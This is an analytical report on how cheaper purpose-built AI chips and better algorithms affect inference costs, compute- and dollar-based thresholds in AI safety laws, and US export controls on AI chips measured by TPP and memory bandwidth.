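The performance claims need more caution. According to Liu and colleagues, the system would produce 249,960 tokens a second, 5,555 times as many as an H100, with about 1,000 times the energy efficiency. That token rate is a total for up to 216 conversations, or about 1,157 tokens a second for each. The H100 in the comparison produced 45 tokens a second, but Liu and colleagues do not say how many conversations it was handling.

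That baseline is very low. At 4 bits each, 120 billion parameters take up about 60 gigabytes, which the H100 can read in 18 milliseconds at its full memory bandwidth. Even if it read the whole model for each step, it could take about 56 steps a second. Each step could add a token to every conversation in the batch, so 11 conversations would, in principle, bring the total above 600 tokens a second.

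The cost advantage that Liu and colleagues calculate for their hardware depends on how many tokens each H100 produces. They compare one rack of their hardware, at $186 million over three years, with 10,000 H100s at $530 million. Because the rack would also produce more tokens, they calculate that it is 12.65 times as cost-effective, or 8.57 times with new parameters every year. The first advantage disappears if each H100 produces about 570 tokens a second, and the second disappears at about 390.

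With 216 conversations, the same reasoning gives the H100 a ceiling of 12,000 tokens a second. If it reached only a quarter of that, its tokens would cost about a fifth as much as those from a single hardwired rack. If the developers built 20 racks and spread the development cost over them, the hardwired tokens would cost about a third as much as the H100's, before counting the additional silicon. The hardwired system would also keep a large energy advantage of about 16-fold, though well short of the claimed 1,000-fold.

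### Chips that can load any model

Most specialized inference chips remain programmable, so their owners can switch to a new model without buying new hardware. However, these chips save less money than fully specialized ones could.

Cerebras, which like Groq relies on fast on-chip memory, uses an entire silicon wafer as a single processor. Liu and colleagues recorded 2,940 tokens a second from Cerebras's public service on gpt-oss-120b, 65 times the speed of their H100. But the Cerebras processor has 57 times as much silicon, and its system draws 18 times as much power. It produced only slightly more tokens per square millimeter of silicon and about four times as many per unit of energy, even against an H100 running far below its capacity. These are single-customer speeds, and Cerebras presumably also serves several customers at once, so they do not show which system produces cheaper tokens.

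Liu and colleagues cite figures showing that this class of chip as a whole uses 4 to 20 times less energy than conventional processors. The highest figures come from papers by engineers at Groq and Cerebras. A third company, Etched, has a more specialized design called Sohu, which builds the transformer's sequence of operations into the circuits but leaves the parameters changeable. Sohu could therefore run many language models, but it would be of little use if developers moved to a different kind of network.

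Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, has adopted one of these designs. It licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and hired much of the team behind it, heise online reports. The resulting product, the Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of inference chips that works alongside Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. The Groq chips provide fast responses, at nearly 1,000 tokens a second per user, while the GPUs handle training and most high-volume work. If the Groq chips were also much cheaper per token, Nvidia's customers would have little reason to leave the high-volume work on GPUs.

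Google's TPUs are the most widely used purpose-built alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google design them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million H100s. At that volume, the design cost per chip is very low. Yet TPUs, like Amazon's and Microsoft's chips, use the same type of high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's GPUs, so they face much the same limit when they generate text. Microsoft says its newest chip, Maia 200, delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's hardware. Google may save a good deal by not paying Nvidia's profit margin, but that is a saving in price, which a rival could eliminate by selling GPUs for less.

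### Training

A hardwired chip cannot train a model, because training changes the parameters. Developers train models on GPUs or other flexible accelerators, such as the TPUs Google uses for Gemini. Epoch AI's figure of 49% annual growth in performance per dollar is a better guide to training than to inference, because training depends more on arithmetic and less on memory bandwidth.

Chip designers have sped up training partly by using numbers with fewer bits, which need smaller circuits. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic when it trained its V3 model in 2024, and kept more precise numbers for the steps most sensitive to small errors.

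Because of those exceptions, halving the length of the numbers makes training less than twice as fast. Designers can also repeat the halving only a few times. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 would give at most a fourfold gain in arithmetic, and 4-bit numbers have hardly any precision left to give up. Shorter numbers have cut the cost of training, but by far less than the thousandfold gain from the first DES chips.

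### How fast AI gets cheaper anyway

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Roodman (2026) in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI. Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill.

The best-known example is even more extreme. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the decline at roughly 725-fold. That is more than 80-fold a year, too fast to be taken as the average.

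New capabilities get cheaper fastest, which explains part of the difference. A Chinese summary, 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), reports that the cost of matching the best score so far falls by 66% a quarter at first (about 75-fold a year) and more slowly after two years. It also repeats Epoch AI's warnings that developers may have trained some models to do well on these tests, and that three years of data can't establish every trend precisely.

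Other estimates vary widely. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* estimates a decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for frontier models. It also cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. By all of these estimates, prices fall much faster than chips improve.

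Hardware accounts for a minority of the decline. A 13-fold fall in a year is about 3.7 halvings of the cost, and chips improving at 49% a year would account for about 0.6 of those, or roughly a sixth. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, similarly describe the cost of AI as falling six times faster than the cost of computing power. The rest of the decline comes from better algorithms, smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient software and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* estimates that algorithms alone cut costs about threefold a year. It tried to isolate their effect by looking only at models with published parameters, where competition keeps profits low, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

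Hardware's share of the decline may be more than a sixth for inference, because the 49% figure covers arithmetic but not memory. Epoch AI has since created an index that also counts memory and the connections between chips. By this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Relative to its arithmetic capacity, the average chip therefore became about 1.8 times as good at running agents. If that improvement came at no extra cost, hardware would account for nearly two-fifths of the decline, though this estimate is generous and based on one year of data.

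These rates give a sense of how large a tenfold jump would be.

| Trend | Yearly improvement | Time to a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Chip arithmetic per dollar, 2023 to 2025 | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years |
| The same, with the generous allowance for memory | about 2.6-fold | 2.4 years |
| Cost of a given score, *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Cost of a given score, Roodman | 13-fold | 11 months |
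| Cost of a given score near the frontier, 爱范儿 | about 75-fold | 6 months |

A tenfold saving from a new chip would equal nearly six years of ordinary progress in chip arithmetic, but less than a year of the overall fall in AI prices. It would be a dramatic break in the hardware trend, but might amount to an unusually good year for the price of reaching a given test score.

The type of chip also determines how long the advantage lasts. A flexible accelerator can load each new model, so its saving multiplies with the gains from better algorithms, which a hardwired chip misses. Suppose a hardwired chip's cost per token is a tenth of a GPU's when it arrives. If better algorithms cut the cost of the same performance 13-fold a year, newer models on ordinary GPUs would match the chip's cost after about 11 months. Near the frontier, this would take about six months, and Taalas's two-month turnaround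 would already be a third of that. The chip's owner would have to keep buying new chips to stay ahead, and the old ones would have little resale value.

### Production costs and rental prices

Renting hardware became more expensive for many users in 2026. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found in May that an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. Computing equipment normally loses value as better models arrive, but demand had grown faster than supply.

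Prices were still high in the autumn. In mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the newer B200 was at $9.52 an hour and that H100 and H200 prices had also risen that week.

CNAS attributes the shortage to limited factory capacity. TSMC's chief executive said in late 2025 that demand for its most advanced processes was about three times what the company could produce. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and he did not expect supply to catch up before 2027. Memory was just as scarce, and some types rose in price by more than 600% during 2025. Manufacturers were slow to expand because earlier booms had left them with more capacity than they could use.

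The price of a given level of AI performance still kept falling. For a company that rented the same GPUs throughout, cheaper hardware contributed nothing to that decline, and better models and software also had to offset the higher rent.

A cheaper chip would not immediately lower what customers pay. If a GPU service can sell a million tokens for five cents and a rival can produce them for less than one cent, the rival doesn't need to charge much less than five cents until it can serve a large share of the market. Until then, it keeps most of the saving as profit. The HC1 could reach that scale sooner than a new GPU because it uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor TSMC's newest processes, where the shortages are worst. A company or government that orders such chips for its own use pays the production cost, rather than the market price, from the first day.

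## Rules that count training operations or dollars

Training the same model on cheaper chips takes the same number of operations but less money. The model may therefore fall below a law's dollar threshold while remaining covered by a law that counts operations. Legislators in Europe, California and New York have tried different combinations of these tests, and some have added a test of the developer's revenue.

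### What the laws count

| Law | Operations used in training | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ | none | duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | more than 10²⁶ | training cost over $100 million | vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ | developer's revenue over $500 million, for the stricter duties | in force since January 2026 |
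| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | more than 10²⁶ | training cost over $100 million | amended before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | more than 10²⁶ | developer's revenue over $500 million | takes effect in January 2027 |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model trained with fewer operations if the model's abilities justify it.

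California's SB 53 sets the threshold ten times higher and counts fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) as well as the original training run. Every developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, according to a California Assembly analysis. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. A committee added the revenue test, initially set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening small start-ups, according to an earlier Assembly analysis. Legislators later raised the figure in response to the bill's opponents.

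The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model, meaning trained on its outputs, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that replaced the training-cost test with California's revenue test. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California and New York laws with a similar one in Illinois.

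The New York bill followed California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Like the New York bill, SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training met both thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. The bill's text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, adds a $10 million threshold for fine-tuned versions of covered models. Developers would have calculated these costs from the average market price of renting cloud computing, and the dollar thresholds would have risen each year with inflation.

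### A training run at a tenth of the price

Suppose that a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and each chip costs $2 an hour. That speed is about 40% of what Nvidia advertises for an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69.4 million chip-hours

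69.4 million chip-hours × $2 = about $139 million

Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. The $139 million covers only the final run, not salaries, data or failed experiments.

With hardware ten times cheaper per operation, the same run costs about $14 million. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations would still be above California's and New York's current thresholds, and far above the EU's, but it would no longer meet the $100 million test in SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act. Because those bills required both conditions, the dollar test would in effect have raised the operation threshold to about 7.2 × 10²⁶, the number of operations $100 million buys at the lower price.

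A 28% fall in the price of computing, far less than a tenfold one, would have been enough to open this gap, because it would bring the cost of the example run down to $100 million. That would take about ten months if chips improved at Epoch AI's average of 49% a year. The inflation adjustment would have widened the gap by raising the threshold while the price of computing fell.

Using rental prices makes the outcome less predictable. At the mid-October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, the example run would cost $190 million. So a chip shortage can make a dollar test stricter for a while, even as chips improve. A company that built its own cheap chips would not immediately escape the test, because SB 1047 based the cost on the market price, which might take years to fall, and not on the company's own expenses. It is unclear what price the company should use for a chip that nobody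 rents out, and SB 1047 left the developer to make a reasonable assessment.

An operation count avoids these problems. It also still works when chip designers make arithmetic cheaper by using shorter numbers, because under SB 53 an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers. Cheaper chips do change how many developers can reach the threshold and how visible they are. If the cheaper chip is also ten times as fast, the example run needs 3,200 chips for 90 days, which many more companies could buy and fewer outsiders would notice.

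Some of those companies would have too little revenue to meet SB 53's revenue test. A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue could hardly spend $139 million on one training run, but it might be able to spend $14 million. The law would require it to report incidents and publish some information about its model, but not to have a safety framework. Even without cheaper hardware, revenue is an imperfect guide to what a company can spend. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product.

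### Who gains from cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training: an access effect, where more developers can afford to train a model of a given performance, and a performance effect, where each developer can train a better model for the same money. Because both happen at once, the leading developers can stay ahead while others catch up to the leaders' earlier performance.

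An extended version, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), puts the relationship between money and performance into two steps:

operations = f_h(dollars)

performance = f_a(operations)

Here f_h is the price-performance of hardware, which determines how many operations a sum of money buys, and f_a is the efficiency of algorithms, which determines how good a model those operations produce. A dollar test measures spending, while an operation count measures the operations that spending buys. A change in hardware prices therefore does not alter the model performance available just below an operation threshold. A better algorithm raises the performance available just below either kind of threshold, so it weakens both tests.

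The example can be extended to three developers whose budgets stay the same while hardware becomes ten times cheaper.

| Budget for one training run | Operations before | Operations after |
|---|---|---|
| $139 million | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| $13.9 million | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| $1.39 million | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |

The richest developer still has ten times as much training compute as the second. It will probably be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, so Pilz and colleagues want governments to scrutinize the largest investors most closely. But the second developer can now train the model that only the richest could train before. If that model could help someone carry out a serious attack, it still can after the richest developer has trained a better one.

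Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading companies could still provide some protection by using better models, and more copies of them, to detect threats from weaker ones, for example in cybersecurity. They doubt this works everywhere, because a very good model for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxin that someone had designed with a slightly worse one. The leaders' advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra computing power has hardly improved them since.

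Pilz and colleagues begin by assuming, for simplicity, that developers keep their spending constant, have equal access to improvements, and use only models they have trained themselves. They acknowledge that leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and may keep new hardware and algorithms to themselves.

Equal access is the assumption that matters most for purpose-built hardware. A company that designs a cheaper training chip for its own use gets the whole performance effect, and other developers get no access effect until it sells or rents out the chips. The first sign of cheaper hardware would then be a wider lead for that company. An operation count would still cover its models, as would a revenue test if the company were already large. The number of small developers above the threshold would rise only after the chips reached the market.

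The third assumption fails whenever a developer publishes a model's parameters, and no threshold on training applies to the people who download them.

### Algorithms have already weakened the threshold

The strongest recent evidence about the 10²⁶ line comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed on December 4 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He added that outside estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had been the main source of the recent growth in capabilities.

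*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even so, a law that regulates only models above that threshold would miss several of the most capable models of 2026.

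Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew this conclusion himself. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for the models of large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. His argument carries some weight because he thought the rule would burden his own company.

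The threshold of 10²⁶ operations entered US policy in October 2023, in an executive order by President Biden that his successor has since revoked. If algorithms improved threefold a year, as *The Price of Progress* estimates, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations then would take about 3 × 10²⁴ by December 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold. If chips improved 49% a year over the same period, the cost of each operation would fall by a factor of about 3.4, but the number of operations would not change.

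The next table applies a tenfold improvement of each kind to a model that originally takes slightly more than 10²⁶ operations and $139 million to train. The model has the same capabilities in every row.

| Change | Operations | Cost | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? | Over $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | just over 10²⁶ | $139 million | yes | yes | yes |
| Hardware ten times cheaper | just over 10²⁶ | $14 million | yes | yes | no |
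| Algorithms ten times better | just over 10²⁵ | $14 million | yes | no | no |
| Both | just over 10²⁵ | $1.4 million | yes | no | no |

Algorithms have thus reduced the operation count, which hardware alone cannot do. The model in the last row should worry regulators most, because it is below the American thresholds and a small company could afford it.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements work well only in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. If a leading company measures progress on its own large runs, the resulting rate may therefore exaggerate how quickly smaller developers can catch up. Cheaper chips don't favor large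 runs in this way, provided that small developers can buy or rent them.

### Are fixed thresholds still useful?

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models can outperform much larger old ones. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion and came out about seven months earlier. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token of training data, the newer model took about a fifth as many operations to train. A count of training operations also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers, even though more time to reason can make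 a model more capable.

Some dangerous models may fall far below these thresholds. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a specialized model that predicts protein structures. Training it took about 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of the American threshold, and similar tools might help someone develop a biological weapon. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models could prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

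Lennart Heim, one of the three researchers who described the access and performance effects, has defended the thresholds for the narrower purpose of deciding which models deserve a closer look. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), he and Leonie Koessler argued that compute is the best available tool for this. It is cheap to measure and roughly related to capability, and developers can estimate it before there is a model to test. In their view, regulators should then use other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do, to decide which precautions it needs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which Heim wrote with Matteo Pistillo and two others, takes the same position.

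A compute threshold can be a crude measure of risk and still work as a first filter if a better test follows. But nobody applies the better test to models below the threshold, which is why Kaplan's disclosure is serious. The EU's law handles this problem better than SB 53 does, because its threshold is lower and the Commission can designate a model below it as subject to the same rules.

The disclosure also casts doubt on another advantage Heim and Koessler saw in compute, which is that outsiders can check it. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and outside estimates for Claude were wrong. A regulator could demand a company's records, but would first need a reason to ask. Purpose-built chips would make independent estimates even harder, because outsiders might not know how many chips the company had or how fast they were.

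David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the obvious remedy of a lower threshold, which Anthropic has proposed setting at 10²⁵ operations. In October 2026 he warned that a federal bill using that figure, a bill he said Anthropic had written, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later said the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, which he estimated at 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

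Kaplan's statement, made four days later, weakens that comparison, at least for Anthropic. If a leading model used just under 10²⁶ operations, it used less than ten times the proposed threshold. But Sacks's worry about the future is reasonable. On the assumptions of the example, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million today and would cost $1.4 million on hardware ten times cheaper. Unless the rule also considered the developer's size, it would then cover many start-ups whose models were far behind the frontier.

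Hooker preferred to combine other measures of risk with a threshold that moves with the industry, such as one that covers only models trained with much more compute than others of the same period. Such a threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028. It also forecasts that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover about 15 new models a year. These forecasts rely on public estimates of training compute, so Kaplan's correction may affect them.

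A threshold that rises with the largest training runs keeps covering the leading developers as they reach new capabilities (the performance effect), but it doesn't address the spread of existing capabilities to more developers (the access effect). If 10²⁶ operations are enough to produce a model that can help with a serious attack, that model is no safer once the leaders use 10²⁷. The rising threshold would exempt such models just as more developers became able to train them, and cheaper hardware would speed up both changes.

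Another option is to measure performance directly. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In the two-step formula, loss is a measure of performance, so neither cheaper chips nor better algorithms would let a more capable model stay under the limit. But developers know the loss only once training is under way, and pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit.

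*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies instead of individual models. Such a law would cover a developer's conduct as a whole, based on a trigger such as its spending on AI research. Anthropic would then remain covered however efficiently it trained its next model. This approach makes sense if the main dangers appear first at a few rich companies. But a spending trigger has the same weakness as a dollar test, because a newcomer with cheap hardware might never spend enough to be covered.

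*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's advisers wrote before SB 53 was passed, judged general measures of a developer, such as revenue or the number of employees, mostly undesirable as thresholds. It preferred training compute combined with other measures. The legislature nonetheless combined compute with revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices still open to the officials who implement it.

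One way to reach small developers without lowering the threshold for everyone is to regulate the companies that provide computing power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 would have placed duties on these companies as well as on developers. A cloud company can see that a customer has ordered enough chips for a very large training run, whatever the customer's revenue. This approach works less well if cheaper hardware shrinks the order or if the developer owns the chips.

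California may set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. In November 2026, experts and state agencies recommended that it do so and require independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards would not depend on the price of training, but they would bring back the burden on start-ups that the legislature added the revenue test to avoid.

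## Export rules that measure the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records a comment on the US Commerce Department's first restrictions on selling AI chips to China. The commenter stated the cost assumption behind the restrictions, which was that China could probably make the advanced chips it needed for military AI, but "at significant cost and on a slower timeline". The department replied that the most advanced weapons, and the supercomputers that help design them, do depend on advanced chips.

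Officials wanted sellers to be able to work out from a data sheet whether a chip needs a license, and they chose a measure of how fast the chip does arithmetic. But generating text usually depends more on memory bandwidth, so a chip can score low on this measure and still be very good at inference.

### How the score works

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections but kept the arithmetic. A year later the department dropped the connection test and defined a new score, total processing performance (TPP):

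TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula includes a factor of 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Sellers must use the chip's theoretical peak. If a chip handles numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts.

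Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast but the bit length is half, so the TPP is the same. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2,368, or 15% of the H100's.

The 2023 rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could assemble a powerful system from many small chips that were each below the TPP limit. A data-center chip falls under the rule if it meets the conditions in any row of this table.

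| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

For the lower tier, an exception let sellers notify the government instead of applying for a full license. The H20 required neither. It uses a piece of silicon the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2.9. Its TPP was 32 points below one of the lower limits, and its density was 0.3 points below the other. Nvidia had evidently designed it to stay just under the limits, much as software companies in the 1990s shipped encryption with the longest keys the export rules allowed.

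### A low score and fast memory

In *Ban the H20*, an early 2025 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala pointed out that the H20 was better than the H100 at some inference. The H20 had 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.4. He reported that the H20's peak output was 20% higher and that it took 25% less time per token when serving few users at once.

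Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same result. A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, and dividing a chip's memory bandwidth by that size gives its top speed for one user. Nvidia's exact bandwidth figure for the H100 is 3,350 gigabytes a second.

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens a second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 tokens a second

The H20 is 19% faster, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's.

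The H100 overtakes the H20 when batches are large enough. On the same model, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous conversations, producing some 2,100 tokens a second in total. The H100 matches that rate at about 44 conversations and can, in principle, go on to reach 14,000 tokens a second. However, a single H100 has only 10 gigabytes left for the stored records of conversations after loading the model. By Patel and Singh's formula, 44 conversations would fit only if they averaged fewer than 700 tokens each. An operator who links several H100s has much more memory and can use their extra arithmetic capacity, so the H20's advantage is greatest for small installations and long conversations.

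That advantage also depends on how developers design their models. The Chinese company DeepSeek found a way to shrink the conversation record by more than 90%. Somala acknowledged that chips then spend less time waiting for memory on short and medium-length tasks, which widens the lead of the chips with the fastest arithmetic.

SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. A million H20s have the same TPP as about 150,000 H100s, but the same memory bandwidth as nearly 1.2 million. TPP is a reasonable guide to how much training the chips could do, and memory bandwidth to how fast they could generate text for small groups of users, so a regulator who looked only at TPP would have missed most of China's gain in inference.

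### Controls on memory

In December 2024 the department began to control high-bandwidth memory itself, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the inclusion of this memory as a way to close potential loopholes. The control made it harder for Chinese companies to buy memory stacks for their own accelerators, but it did not stop sales of the H20, which came with its memory already attached.

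In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for the H20, which it did by writing to Nvidia rather than changing the published thresholds. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. In July the company said officials had promised to grant licenses, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

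The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the published license policy in January 2026. Officials consider exports to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The table compares those limits with three Nvidia chips. Its last column divides bandwidth by the size of the 70-gigabyte model.

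| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 48 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 57 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 69 |
| January 2026 limits | 21,000 | 6,500 | 93 |

The new policy therefore measured bandwidth, the right quantity for inference, but set the limit high. The H200, which the rule lists as an example of a qualifying chip, has 20% more bandwidth than the H20 and nearly seven times its TPP. In nine months, the US had gone from requiring a license for the H20 to considering sales of a chip that is better at both training and inference.

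Under the easier policy, a seller's exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The policy applies only to chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia could not use it for another chip made only for China, because without American sales the export limit would be zero.

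Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that a 25% tariff announced the day before uses the same two measures. One of its ranges covers chips like the H200, with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese buyers have to enter the United States for testing, so the government can collect the tariff then. The tariff raises the chips' price, but Chinese buyers can still get them.

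### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever the chips were going. This requirement did not cover, for example, a Malaysian data center that bought the chips for itself and sold computing time to a Chinese customer.

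The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since November 19. It requires a license when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing power to such companies. The rule applies to data centers anywhere, but exempts commercial recommendation systems like those of online shops and social media. Data centers that already provide such services have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

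According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a significant volume means more than 12 million TPP at one data center or across several that operate as a unified whole. That is about 758 H100s. At the speed assumed in the earlier training example, they would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. So a Chinese developer that stayed under the limit at a single site could not train the largest models there.

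A company that only wanted to run models could lose little by sending its users' requests to several unconnected data centers, each under the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the government would count them together, and to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers.

Because the limit is in TPP, it also allows far more inference on some chips than on others. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 5,070 H20s or 758 H100s, and the H20s would have eight times the combined memory bandwidth. However, the new control covers chips in the two tiers of the 2023 rule, and the H20 scores too low for either, so the control would probably not apply to a data center full of H20s.

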